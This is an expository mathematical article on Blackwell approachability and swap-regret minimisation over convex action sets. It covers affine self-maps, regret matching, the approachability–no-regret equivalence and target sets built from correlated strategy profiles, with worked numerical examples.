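# Blackwell approachability and swap-regret minimisation over convex sets

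## What is swap regret over a convex set?

Regret measures how much less a decision-maker would have lost over a series of decisions by following some simple alternative to what they did. For swap regret, each alternative is a rule of the form "whenever you did this, do that instead", applied in every round. Blackwell approachability, which David Blackwell introduced in 1956, is a theory of repeated games in which each round produces a vector instead of a single number. It gives conditions under which a player can steer the average of those vectors into a chosen convex set, whatever the opponent does. A player can keep swap regret low by solving a steering problem of this kind, even when the possible actions form a convex set, such as a ball or the strategy space of a card game.

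### The repeated game

A learner and an adversary play T rounds. The learner chooses actions from a set P in d-dimensional space, and the adversary chooses loss vectors from a set L in the same space. Both sets are convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two points in a set stays inside it, and compact, meaning that they are bounded and include their boundary.

1. The learner picks an action pₜ in P, knowing only the earlier rounds.
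2. The adversary, who may have seen pₜ, reveals a loss vector ℓₜ in L.
3. The learner loses ⟨ℓₜ, pₜ⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. One can read ℓ as a list of prices and p as a list of quantities. A negative loss is a gain. Because the learner sees the whole vector ℓₜ after the round, and not just the amount lost, it can calculate the loss any other action would have produced. Losses are usually scaled to lie between −1 and 1, so |⟨ℓ, p⟩| ≤ 1 for all ℓ in L and p in P. The losses need not follow a pattern or a probability distribution, and a guarantee must hold for every sequence the adversary could produce.

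In the textbook case, the learner chooses at random from N actions. Then pₜ lists the probability of each action, P is the probability simplex (all lists of N nonnegative numbers that sum to 1), and ⟨ℓₜ, pₜ⟩ is the expected loss. The corners of the simplex are the pure actions, which put all the probability on one of the N actions.

### From fixed actions to swaps

External regret compares the learner with the best single action:

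External regret = Σₜ ⟨ℓₜ, pₜ⟩ − min over p in P of Σₜ ⟨ℓₜ, p⟩.

The general notion replaces the single action by a self-map, a function φ that sends every point of P to a point of P. For a class Φ of self-maps,

Φ-regret = Σₜ ⟨ℓₜ, pₜ⟩ − min over φ in Φ of Σₜ ⟨ℓₜ, φ(pₜ)⟩.

A self-map depends on the action alone. It cannot depend on the round number or on the loss, so two rounds with the same action get the same replacement. If Φ contains only the constant maps, which send every action to one point, Φ-regret is external regret. Linear swap regret takes for Φ the set End(P) of affine self-maps, those of the form φ(p) = Mp + a with a d×d matrix M and a vector a:

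Linear swap regret = Σₜ ⟨ℓₜ, pₜ⟩ − min over (M, a) in End(P) of Σₜ ⟨ℓₜ, Mpₜ + a⟩.

Full swap regret allows any function from P to P as the swap. This is a severe standard because, if the learner never plays exactly the same point twice, some function sends each pₜ to the action that was best against ℓₜ. The learner's loss is then compared with the lowest possible loss in every round.

Enlarging the class of maps can only raise the regret, so external regret is at most linear swap regret, which is at most full swap regret. In *No-Regret Learning in Convex Games*, Gordon, Greenwald and Marks (2008) placed a class for sequential games between the constant and linear maps, and "finite-element" maps between the linear maps and all functions. Finite-element maps cut a polytope into simplices and apply a separate affine rule to each. They showed that all five notions of regret differ, because a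 learner can have no regret for one class and positive regret for the next larger class.

Swap regret was defined earlier for finite sets of actions. Blum and Mansour, in *From External to Internal Regret*, define it for N actions using the N^N functions F that replace each action i with an action F(i). Internal regret, an earlier notion, allows only one action to be replaced, which they illustrate with "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". Swap regret is at most N times internal regret.

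In all these cases the aim is regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero. If every player of a repeated game keeps swap regret this low, their average joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of recommended actions from which no player gains by deviating. Low swap regret also protects a learner with finitely many actions from manipulation, because an opponent who plans ahead gains no more in the long run than one who openly commits to a fixed strategy.

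### Zero external regret, positive swap regret

A learner chooses between two actions, A and B, over three rounds. It plays A in round 1, tosses a fair coin to choose in round 2 and plays B in round 3.

| Round | Probability of B | Loss of A | Loss of B | Learner's loss | Loss after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| 2 | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

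Always playing A would have given a total loss of 1, as would always playing B. The learner's total loss was also 1, so its external regret is zero. The swap in the last column changes "surely A" to B and the coin toss to A, and leaves "surely B" alone. This reduces the total loss to 0, and the full swap regret is 1.

The swap in the table is not affine, because it sends both ends of the segment to B but the midpoint to A. An affine map that sends both ends to B must send the midpoint to B too. With two actions, zero external regret implies zero linear swap regret. Every affine self-map of the segment is a mixture of four maps: the identity, always A, always B, and the exchange of A and B. In each round, the learner's loss and the loss after the exchange sum to the loss of A plus the loss of B. A learner who does no worse than both always A and always B therefore does no worse than the exchange.

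With only three actions, external regret can be zero while linear swap regret is positive. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang, 2026) gives an example, restated here in losses. In each round, one action has loss 0 and the other two have loss 1. The zero-loss action is 3, then 2, then 1, and the learner plays 3, then 1, then 2, for a total loss of 2. Each fixed action also has a total loss of 2, since it has zero loss in exactly one round, so the external regret is zero. Swapping actions 1 and 2 would have reduced the learner's total loss to zero. This swap is a linear map of the simplex, so linear swap regret is 2 after three rounds, and it grows in proportion to T if the pattern repeats.

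### Action sets that are not simplices

Many decisions have more structure than a choice from a finite list. A learner who sets a probability for each of two separate yes-or-no choices picks a point in the square [0,1]², and with n choices the point lies in an n-dimensional cube. In a Bayesian game, a strategy fixes a probability distribution for each piece of private information the player might have, so P is a product of simplices. If the learner picks a direction and a step of limited length, the action set is a ball, which has no corners.

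Sequential games such as poker give the most intricate sets. Farina and Pipis (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games*, work with a small tree. At decision point A the player chooses option 1 or 2. Option 1 leads to point B or point C, depending on moves outside the player's control, with two options at each. Option 2 leads to point D, with three. A randomised strategy is a vector x with one nonnegative entry per option, subject to

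- x[A1] + x[A2] = 1,
- x[B3] + x[B4] = x[A1],
- x[C5] + x[C6] = x[A1],
- x[D7] + x[D8] + x[D9] = x[A2].

The probabilities in x for the actions at B must sum to the probability of option 1, and so must those at C. The vectors x that satisfy these constraints form a polytope, and the expected loss is linear in x, so the game fits the protocol above.

One could always return to a simplex by treating each corner of P as a separate action, but P can have very many corners. A player who has to prepare for twenty possible two-way decisions has 2²⁰ deterministic plans, more than a million, although forty probabilities are enough to describe a randomised strategy. Algorithms whose computation or regret grows with the number of corners soon become useless on such sets.

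### Why affine self-maps

On a simplex, every mixed action splits into pure actions in exactly one way, so a rule for pure actions extends uniquely to mixtures. On other convex sets, some points split in more than one way. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the centre of the square, (½, ½), which is an even mixture of (0,0) and (1,1) but also of (0,1) and (1,0). If a rule sends (0,0) and (1,1) to (0,0), and sends (0,1) and (1,0) to (1,1), then the centre goes to (0,0) under the first split and (1,1) under the second, so the rule does not determine what the learner should have done.

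Affine maps avoid the problem because, however a point is written as a mixture of other points, they send it to the same mixture of those points' images. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* that, for linear maps, a learner who would announce a probability distribution over actions can play its mean instead and keep the same guarantee. For nonlinear maps, the guarantees for the distribution and its mean can differ.

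In the square, with x and y as the probabilities of two choices, the affine maps include "reverse the first choice", (x, y) → (1 − x, y), and "do for the first choice what you did for the second", (x, y) → (y, y). They also include partial changes, such as moving x halfway towards y. They leave out anything with a threshold, such as "switch if x exceeds ½", and anything that multiplies the two probabilities. What remains is still a rich set of consistent changes of behaviour, and its shape depends on P:

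- On the simplex, the linear self-maps are the stochastic matrices, whose columns are probability distributions. Column i is the replacement for pure action i. The extreme cases are exactly the N^N functions of Blum and Mansour, so linear swap regret on the simplex is their swap regret.
- On the unit ball, the linear self-maps are the matrices that never lengthen a vector.
- On the cube [−1,1]^d, a matrix is a self-map when the absolute values in each of its rows sum to at most 1.

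Using a smaller class than all functions is also necessary, because full swap regret is intractable on general convex sets. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that, on some strategy sets of sequential games, every learner needs a number of rounds exponential in a power of d to make its average full swap regret small.

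### The constant term

Despite its name, linear swap regret uses affine maps p → Mp + a, and the constant a is essential. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Suppose the zero vector lies in P and Φ contains only the maps p → Mp. A learner who plays 0 in every round then has zero regret whatever the adversary does, because every matrix sends 0 to 0. But on the segment [−1,1], with the loss ℓₜ = 1 in every round, this learner's total loss after T rounds is 0, while always playing −1 would have given −T. Allowing a constant term adds the map with M = 0 and a = −1, so the regret then counts this missed improvement. Setting M = 0 gives every constant map, so linear swap regret is never below external regret.

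On the simplex, any affine map Mp + a can be written as a linear map. The coordinates of p sum to 1, so adding a to every column of M has the same effect as adding a to Mp. The same is true of the strategy polytopes of sequential games if we add a coordinate that always equals 1, so Farina and Pipis define their linear maps without a constant.

### Mathematical vocabulary

The Euclidean norm ‖x‖ of a vector x is its length, the square root of ⟨x, x⟩. The absolute value of the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality).

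The tensor product ℓ⊗p is the d×d table of all products of a coordinate of ℓ with a coordinate of p, with ℓᵢpⱼ in row i and column j. It separates what happened in a round from the swap one might apply to it. Reading matrices as long vectors, one has ⟨ℓ, Mp⟩ = ⟨M, ℓ⊗p⟩, and with the constant term

⟨ℓ, Mp + a⟩ = ⟨M, ℓ⊗p⟩ + ⟨a, ℓ⟩.

In round 2 of the two-action example, p = (½, ½) and ℓ = (0, 1), so ℓ⊗p has the rows (0, 0) and (½, ½). The matrix that exchanges A and B has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding the products gives ½, the loss after the exchange. The pair (ℓ⊗p, ℓ) is therefore enough to compute the loss after any affine swap in that round.

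The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the Euclidean length of the vector of its entries, so the d×d identity matrix has norm √d. For a map with a constant term, ‖(M, a)‖² = ‖M‖² + ‖a‖² by convention. The Frobenius norm of ℓ⊗p is ‖ℓ‖‖p‖.

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set containing them, or equivalently the set of their weighted averages. The polar set of P consists of the vectors ℓ with ⟨ℓ, p⟩ ≤ 1 for every p in P. If P contains −p whenever it contains p, the polar set is the largest loss set that the scaling |⟨ℓ, p⟩| ≤ 1 permits; otherwise, the largest is the polar set of the convex hull of P and its mirror image −P. The polar of a ball of radius r is a ball of radius 1/r, so stretching the action set shrinks the loss set. The polar of the cube [−1,1]^d is the set of vectors whose absolute coordinates sum to at most 1.

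The minimax theorem concerns a game in which one player picks p to make a number f(p, ℓ) small and the other picks ℓ to make it large. Moving second can never hurt, since the second player sees the first one's choice. The theorem gives conditions under which moving second does not help either:

min over p of max over ℓ of f(p, ℓ) = max over ℓ of min over p of f(p, ℓ).

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928 for mixed strategies over finite sets of actions. It also holds on general compact convex sets if f is continuous, convex in p and concave in ℓ. Without such a condition it can fail. For example, suppose both players choose numbers in [0,1] and f is the squared distance between them. If the minimiser moves second, it copies the other number and gets 0. If it moves first, its best choice is ½, which gives a value of ¼. The functions that matter for linear swap regret have the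 form ⟨U, (ℓ⊗p, ℓ)⟩ with a constant matrix U. The theorem applies to them because they are affine in p and linear in ℓ.

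## How does Blackwell's theorem turn a condition on payoffs into a regret bound?

Regret against one alternative is a single number. A learner who wants low regret against many alternatives must keep many such numbers small at once, so the payoff in each round is a vector. The minimax theorem does not cover games with vector payoffs, but Blackwell's theorem does when the game is repeated and only the average payoff matters.

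### Games with vector payoffs

In a vector-payoff game, the learner picks p from P, the adversary picks ℓ from L, and the payoff is a vector g(p, ℓ). The function g is affine in each argument when the other is fixed. The learner wants the payoff to lie in a closed, convex target set S.

If the payoff is a single number and the target is all numbers up to some c, then by the minimax theorem a learner who can reach the target after seeing ℓ can also reach it by moving first. This can fail when the payoff has two coordinates. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives a small counterexample. Both players choose numbers in [0,1], the payoff is the pair (p, ℓ), and the target S is the diagonal, where the two coordinates are equal. A learner who sees ℓ first can reach S by choosing p = ℓ, but a learner who moves first cannot guarantee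 reaching it, because no single p equals every possible ℓ.

In a repeated game, however, the learner can bring the average payoff close to the diagonal by playing the adversary's number from the previous round. The sum of the learner's numbers minus the sum of the adversary's is then the learner's first number minus the adversary's last, because the other terms cancel. The two averages therefore differ by at most 1/T after T rounds, so the average payoff is within 1/T of the diagonal, even if no single payoff lies on it.

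The target S is approachable if the learner has a strategy that makes the Euclidean distance from the average payoff to S tend to zero for every sequence of adversary choices. The strategy may use everything that happened in earlier rounds.

### The half-space condition and the response condition

A half-space is everything on one side of a hyperplane, {z : ⟨u, z⟩ ≤ c} for some direction u and number c. The learner can force a half-space if some action p puts g(p, ℓ) inside it for every ℓ. In 1956, Blackwell, in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, found out exactly which convex sets are approachable. Shimkin (2018), in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, gives the theorem with two equivalent conditions, either of which is necessary and sufficient:

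- The learner can force every half-space that contains S (the half-space condition).
- For every ℓ in L there is a p in P with g(p, ℓ) in S (the response condition).

The proof that the conditions are equivalent uses the minimax theorem. Suppose the response condition holds, and let {z : ⟨u, z⟩ ≤ c} be any half-space containing S. In the game with scalar payoff ⟨u, g(p, ℓ)⟩, a learner who moves second can keep the payoff at or below c by choosing a reply that puts g(p, ℓ) in S. The scalar payoff is affine in each player's choice, so by the minimax theorem a learner who moves first can also keep it at or below c, which is what it means to force the half-space.

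For the converse, suppose some ℓ₀ has no reply. As p varies, the payoffs g(p, ℓ₀) fill a compact convex set that does not meet S. A hyperplane separates the two sets, and the half-space containing S contains none of these payoffs, so the learner cannot force that half-space. The condition is also necessary for approachability, because an adversary who plays ℓ₀ in every round keeps the average payoff in the compact set, at least a fixed positive distance from S.

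When the target set is the diagonal p = ℓ, the learner can force the half-space p ≤ ℓ by playing 0 and the half-space p ≥ ℓ by playing 1. It cannot force both in a single round because they need different actions, but in a repeated game it can switch between the two actions as the average payoff drifts.

Abernethy and colleagues remark that the half-space version is usually credited to Blackwell, and that the response version is essentially one of his corollaries. The response condition is usually easier to check, because one only has to find a good reply to a known ℓ. Principato and Stoltz (2026) observe in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* that most work on approachability starts from the half-space condition because it comes with an explicit strategy. They call the half-space condition primal and the response condition dual.

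### Blackwell's algorithm

The strategy uses one half-space per round.

1. Compute the average ḡ of all payoffs so far.
2. Project ḡ onto S, which means finding the point π of S closest to ḡ.
3. If ḡ already lies in S, play any action.
4. Otherwise let u = ḡ − π, the direction from the target to the average, and take the half-space {z : ⟨u, z⟩ ≤ ⟨u, π⟩}. It contains S, touches S at π and leaves ḡ outside.
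5. Play an action that forces this half-space, observe the new payoff and return to the first step.

In the last step, the learner finds its action by solving an ordinary minimax problem, choosing p to minimise the largest value of ⟨u, g(p, ℓ)⟩ over all ℓ. The half-space condition guarantees that this minimum is at most ⟨u, π⟩.

In the diagonal game, the algorithm plays 0 when the learner's average exceeds the adversary's and 1 when it is lower. The new payoff can be far from S and still pull the average toward S, as long as it lands on the other side of the hyperplane from the current average.

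### The rate

The convergence proof rests on an elementary fact that Anagnostides and colleagues call the Pythagorean lemma. Let x₁, …, x_T be vectors of length at most B, and suppose that each has a non-positive inner product with the sum of the vectors before it. Then

‖x₁ + … + x_T‖ ≤ B√T.

For the proof, write Xₜ for the sum of the first t vectors and expand the square:

‖Xₜ‖² = ‖Xₜ₋₁‖² + 2⟨Xₜ₋₁, xₜ⟩ + ‖xₜ‖² ≤ ‖Xₜ₋₁‖² + B².

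The squared length of the running sum starts at zero and grows by at most B² per round, so after T rounds it is at most TB² and the length is at most B√T. Without the condition on inner products, all the vectors could point the same way and their sum could have length BT. The B√T bound is sharp even in the plane, because if every new vector has length B and is perpendicular to the running sum, Pythagoras' theorem gives a length of exactly B√T.

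If the target is the single point 0, the lemma applies directly. The projection π is always 0, so u points in the direction of the running sum. Forcing the half-space {z : ⟨u, z⟩ ≤ 0} means ensuring that the next payoff has a non-positive inner product with that sum. By the lemma, the sum has length at most B√T, so the average has length at most B/√T.

For a general target the projection point moves from round to round, so the calculation needs one adjustment, which Farina (2021), in *Blackwell approachability and regret minimization on simplex domains*, carries out. Let Dₜ be t times the distance from the average payoff to S after t rounds. Let ḡ and π be the average after t − 1 rounds and its projection, and gₜ the new payoff. The distance from the new average to S is at most its distance to the old point π, so

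Dₜ² ≤ ‖(t − 1)(ḡ − π) + (gₜ − π)‖² = Dₜ₋₁² + 2(t − 1)⟨ḡ − π, gₜ − π⟩ + ‖gₜ − π‖².

Because gₜ lies in the forced half-space, the inner product is at most zero. If B now bounds the distance between a payoff and a projection point, D_T² is at most TB², and

distance from the average payoff to S ≤ B/√T.

This bound depends on the number of coordinates only through B. If no payoff is longer than G and S contains the origin, then no projection point is longer than G either, so B is at most 2G. This gives the rate 2G/√T in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026). The rate holds deterministically for every sequence of adversary choices. If the learner instead draws a pure action at random from p in each round and counts that action's payoff, this adds random errors whose average is also of order 1/√T, as Shimkin notes.

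The argument also works if the learner fails to force the half-space in m of the T rounds, and the bound of Lee and colleagues then grows only by a factor of √(1 + 2m). Small errors in every round matter more. Anagnostides and colleagues prove a version of the lemma for approximate solutions, in which the inner product of xₜ with the average of the earlier vectors can be as large as ε. The squared length of the sum is then at most TB² + T²ε, so the average has length at most B/√T + √ε. A learner who solves the minimax problem numerically therefore needs ε to be about 1/T or smaller to keep the 1/√T rate.

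### External regret and regret matching

In 1956, James Hannan published the first no-regret algorithm for a finite set of actions. In the same year, according to Abernethy and colleagues, Blackwell pointed out that approachability gives essentially the same guarantee.

Let P be the probability simplex over d actions, and let all losses lie in [−1, 1]. Give each round a payoff vector r with d coordinates,

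rᵢ = ⟨ℓ, p⟩ − ℓᵢ,

the amount the learner would have saved by playing action i. Let R be the sum of these vectors over all rounds so far. Its coordinate Rᵢ is the regret for not having always played i, and the largest coordinate is the external regret. The learner therefore wants the average payoff to approach the non-positive orthant, the set of vectors with no positive coordinate.

If the learner knows ℓ, it can play the action with the smallest loss, which makes every rᵢ at most zero. The response condition therefore holds, so by Blackwell's theorem the orthant is approachable and no-regret learning is possible.

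The algorithm takes a simple form here. To project onto the orthant, one replaces the positive coordinates by 0. What remains is the direction [R]₊, which keeps the positive regrets and sets the negative ones to 0. The learner has to force ⟨[R]₊, r⟩ ≤ 0. If σ is the sum of the coordinates of [R]₊, then

⟨[R]₊, r⟩ = σ⟨ℓ, p⟩ − ⟨ℓ, [R]₊⟩,

and the choice p = [R]₊/σ makes this zero for every ℓ. So the learner plays each action with probability proportional to its positive regret, and plays anything if no regret is positive. This is regret matching. It has no step size to tune, and it needs to know neither T nor the range of the losses.

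We can use the earlier three-action example as a test. Action 3 has loss 0 first, then action 2, then action 1, and at each point the other two have loss 1. Regret matching starts from equal probabilities.

| Round | Probabilities of actions 1, 2, 3 | Learner's loss | Regrets R after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅔ | −⅓, −⅓, ⅔ |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | −⅓, ⅔, ⅔ |
| 3 | 0, ½, ½ | 1 | ⅔, ⅔, ⅔ |

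The learner's total loss is 2⅔ and each fixed action has a total loss of 2, so the external regret is ⅔. In round 4 all three regrets are equal, so the learner returns to equal probabilities.

For the bound, note that each |rᵢ| is at most 2, so r has length at most 2√d. Adding r to R and then dropping the negative coordinates gives a vector no longer than [R]₊ + r, because in every coordinate the first is at most the absolute value of the second. The calculation in the Pythagorean lemma therefore works for [R]₊ with B = 2√d, and after T rounds

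external regret ≤ ‖[R]₊‖ ≤ 2√(dT).

A popular variant, regret matching⁺, sets negative regrets to zero at the end of each round instead of carrying them into the next. After round 1 in the table, it would store (0, 0, ⅔). An action that did badly early on can therefore be played again without first making up its accumulated negative regret. Farina gives the same bound for both variants, and reports that regret matching⁺ does better in practice and is often preferred for solving games.

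### Swaps on the simplex

Swap regret on the simplex needs a number for each pair of actions. Let

rᵢⱼ = pᵢ(ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ),

the amount the learner would have saved in the round by moving all its probability on i over to j. The sum Rᵢⱼ over all rounds is the regret for not having played j whenever the learner played i. Internal regret is the largest Rᵢⱼ, and swap regret is the sum over i of the largest Rᵢⱼ in row i, where j = i contributes 0.

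The target is again the non-positive orthant, now in the space of d×d matrices. The response condition holds for the same reason as before: if the learner puts all its probability on the action with the smallest loss, no move can save anything. To force the half-space, the learner needs a p for which

Σᵢⱼ [Rᵢⱼ]₊ pᵢ(ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ) ≤ 0 for every ℓ.

Collect the terms that contain the loss of one action k. Its coefficient is pₖ Σⱼ [Rₖⱼ]₊ − Σᵢ pᵢ[Rᵢₖ]₊. The whole expression vanishes for every ℓ if all these coefficients are zero, that is, if

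pₖ Σⱼ [Rₖⱼ]₊ = Σᵢ pᵢ[Rᵢₖ]₊ for every k.

If we think of probability as moving from action i to action j at a rate proportional to the positive regret Rᵢⱼ, the equation holds when as much probability leaves each action as arrives there. Such a p is a stationary distribution of a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. Every Markov chain with finitely many states has at least one stationary distribution, which can be found by solving a system of linear equations.

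On the losses in the table, this learner also starts with equal probabilities and then plays action 3. After round 2 the positive regrets are ⅓ for moving from 1 to 3, ⅓ for moving from 2 to 3 and ⅔ for moving from 3 to 2. None of these is for moving to action 1, so its probability is 0. Actions 2 and 3 balance when ⅓p₂ = ⅔p₃, which gives (0, ⅔, ⅓) for round 3. Regret matching played (0, ½, ½) in that round because it uses only how well each action would have done overall, not which action it would have replaced.

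The Frobenius norm of the payoff matrix satisfies

‖r‖² = Σᵢ pᵢ² Σⱼ (ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ)² ≤ 4d Σᵢ pᵢ² ≤ 4d,

so it is at most 2√d, just as for external regret, although the matrix has d² entries. The Pythagorean calculation gives ‖[R]₊‖ ≤ 2√(dT), and no single entry can exceed the norm:

internal regret ≤ 2√(dT).

For swap regret one could multiply by d, but that is wasteful. Swap regret adds up one entry from each of d rows, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of d numbers is at most √d times their Euclidean length. Hence

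swap regret ≤ √d · 2√(dT) = 2d√T.

Both approachability bounds are larger than the best known rates by a factor of order √(d/log d). Exponential weights, which shift probability by multiplicative factors, give internal regret of order √(T log d), and Blum and Mansour's algorithm gives swap regret of order √(Td log d). The gap comes from using the Euclidean norm, and other norms give better rates.

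In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* proposed a procedure that does not require computing the stationary distribution. A player who has just used action i switches to j with a probability proportional to the positive regret for not having played j in place of i, and otherwise stays with i. The player thus takes one random step of the Markov chain per round. If all players of a game follow the procedure, the empirical frequencies of their joint play converge to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. Hart and Mas-Colell named this procedure "regret-matching", a name later also used for the simpler algorithm for external regret.

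### The equivalence with no-regret learning

The derivations so far obtain low regret from approachability. Abernethy and colleagues proved that, conversely, any algorithm with low external regret over convex sets yields an approachability algorithm. Their main tool is the cone, a set that contains every non-negative multiple of each of its points, such as the non-positive orthant.

Suppose that S is a closed convex cone. Its polar cone S° consists of the vectors θ with ⟨θ, s⟩ ≤ 0 for every s in S. The distance from a point z to S equals the largest value of ⟨θ, z⟩ over all θ in S° of length at most 1. Each such θ also defines a half-space {z : ⟨θ, z⟩ ≤ 0} that contains S. Blackwell's algorithm chooses the half-space by projection. In the new construction a regret-minimising algorithm chooses it:

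1. The regret minimiser picks θₜ from the part of S° inside the unit ball.
2. The learner plays an action that forces {z : ⟨θₜ, z⟩ ≤ 0} and observes the payoff gₜ.
3. The regret minimiser receives −gₜ as its loss vector.

Farina (2021), in *Predictive Blackwell approachability*, gives the proof in a few lines. By the formula for the distance, and because every ⟨θₜ, gₜ⟩ is at most zero,

T × distance = max over θ of Σₜ ⟨θ, gₜ⟩ ≤ max over θ of Σₜ ⟨θ − θₜ, gₜ⟩.

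The right-hand side is the regret of the algorithm that picks the directions. If this regret grows like √T, the distance shrinks like 1/√T.

If the target set S is bounded but not a cone, we add a dimension to turn it into one. We prepend a 1 to every payoff and every point of S, and the new target is the cone of all rays from the origin through the extended points of S. A point's distance to S is at most 1 + ‖S‖ times the extended point's distance to the cone, where ‖S‖ is the length of the longest vector in S.

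The same cones give the reverse construction for an arbitrary compact convex action set P, which may have no finite list of actions to compare with. The payoff is (⟨ℓ, p⟩, −ℓ), and the target is the set of pairs (a, b) with a + ⟨b, q⟩ ≤ 0 for every q in P. The average payoff lies in the target exactly when the learner's average loss is no greater than that of any fixed q in P. The average regret is at most (1 + ‖P‖) times the distance from the average payoff to the target.

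Abernethy and colleagues used the equivalence to build the first efficient algorithm for calibrated forecasting. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other forecast. The payoff vector has one coordinate per possible forecast, which records how far off that forecast was. The response condition holds because a forecaster who knew the chance of rain would announce the nearest possible forecast. The forecaster can force a half-space by randomising between two neighbouring forecasts, which a binary search finds. With forecasts spaced ε apart, the algorithm needs time of order log(1/ε) per round, whereas earlier methods needed a power of 1/ε.

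Shimkin avoids the extra dimension by having an online algorithm choose a direction w in the unit ball to make ⟨w, ḡ⟩ − h(w) large, where h(w) is the largest value of ⟨w, s⟩ over s in S. The maximum over w is the distance from ḡ to S. Blackwell's own algorithm is the simplest case, "follow the leader", which always picks the direction that would have been best over the rounds so far. When the boundary of S is smooth, this approach gives a rate of order (log T)/T, which is faster than 1/√T. The faster rate does not apply to the orthants used for regret, because they have corners.

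These conversions preserve the dependence on T, but factors such as 1 + ‖S‖ can grow with the dimension, so an algorithm that is optimal for one problem may not be optimal after conversion to the other. In 2026, Lee and colleagues added gradient equilibrium to the list of equivalent problems. In gradient equilibrium, the learner must make the average gradient of the losses, each evaluated at the point it plays, approach zero. Algorithms can be converted in both directions, and the conversion worsens the rate by at most a constant factor.

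## How does low swap regret become a target set?

On the simplex, a learner can keep one number for every pair of actions, because every affine self-map is a mixture of finitely many swaps. Other convex sets may have no such finite list. For example, no rotation of the unit disc is a mixture of other affine self-maps, so a payoff vector with one coordinate per swap would need infinitely many coordinates. Anagnostides and colleagues instead keep a summary of the play with d² + d coordinates, which is enough to calculate the regret for every affine swap.

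### The average payoff determines the regret

The payoff in round t is the pair

κₜ = (ℓₜ⊗pₜ, ℓₜ),

known as the correlated strategy profile of the round. Its average over all T rounds is κ̄. The name comes from games with finitely many actions. If x and y list the probabilities with which two players choose their actions, the average of x⊗y is the joint distribution of their actions over the whole game. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues work with this average, and Anagnostides and colleagues put the loss vector in place of the opponent's strategy.

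The loss after a swap φ(p) = Mp + a is ⟨M, ℓ⊗p⟩ + ⟨a, ℓ⟩, or ⟨(M, a), κ⟩ for short. The learner's own loss is the case M = I and a = 0, where I is the identity matrix. The swap would therefore have saved ⟨(I, 0) − (M, a), κₜ⟩ in round t. Adding up the rounds gives

linear swap regret = T · max over (M, a) in End(P) of ⟨(I, 0) − (M, a), κ̄⟩.

The order of the rounds does not matter, and two histories of the same length with the same κ̄ have the same linear swap regret.

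In the three-action example with zero external regret, the learner played 3, 1 and 2 while the zero-loss actions were 3, 2 and 1. The average of ℓ⊗p is

| | Played 1 | Played 2 | Played 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of action 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| Loss of action 2 | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Loss of action 3 | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 |

The diagonal adds up to ⅔, the learner's average loss. A swap picks one entry from each column, and the smallest entry in each column is 0, so the best swap has an average loss of 0. The average regret is therefore ⅔, which gives the total of 2 over three rounds. The entries in each row add up to the average loss of that action, so the separate record of ℓ is redundant on the simplex. On a set such as the disc, that record is needed to compute the effect of the constant a.

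Full swap regret does not depend on κ̄ alone. Suppose the learner plays the three rounds of the earlier two-action example twice, for a full swap regret of 2. In the two coin-toss rounds, A has loss 0 and B has loss 1. If the learner instead plays A for certain in one of these rounds and B for certain in the other, κ̄ stays the same. The learner now plays each action for certain in three rounds, and over each set of three rounds, A and B both have a total loss of 1. No swap helps, so the full swap regret is 0.

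### The approachability space and the target set

The approachability space K contains every average payoff that could occur:

K = convex hull of all (ℓ⊗p, ℓ) with ℓ in L and p in P.

For the target, let b(ℓ) be a best response to ℓ, a point of P with the smallest loss against it. If there are several, a fixed rule picks one. The target set is

S = convex hull of all (ℓ⊗b(ℓ), ℓ) with ℓ in L.

If the learner saw each loss before acting, it could play b(ℓₜ) in every round, and κ̄ would lie in S. In fact the learner acts before seeing the loss, so it has to steer κ̄ towards S over successive rounds.

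Every point of S has zero linear swap regret. To see this, write a point s of S as a weighted average of payoffs (ℓₖ⊗b(ℓₖ), ℓₖ) with weights wₖ. For any affine self-map φ = (M, a),

⟨(I, 0) − (M, a), s⟩ = Σₖ wₖ (⟨ℓₖ, b(ℓₖ)⟩ − ⟨ℓₖ, φ(b(ℓₖ))⟩) ≤ 0.

Each term is non-positive because φ(b(ℓₖ)) is in P, and no point of P has a smaller loss against ℓₖ than b(ℓₖ). The identity map gives 0, so the maximum over all self-maps φ is 0.

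Blackwell's response condition holds because, by the definition of S, the reply b(ℓ) puts the payoff in S for every ℓ. By Blackwell's theorem, S is therefore approachable. (The theorem is about closed sets. If S lacks some of its limit points, one can add them without changing any distance, and they have zero regret too.)

This check works for any rule that assigns an action to each loss, whether or not the action is a *best* response. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) builds a target from any such rule in the same way, and every such target is approachable. Best responses matter only for the regret. Fishelson and Mohri also point out that every bilinear vector payoff is a linear image of the table of products, so other approachability problems fit the same form.

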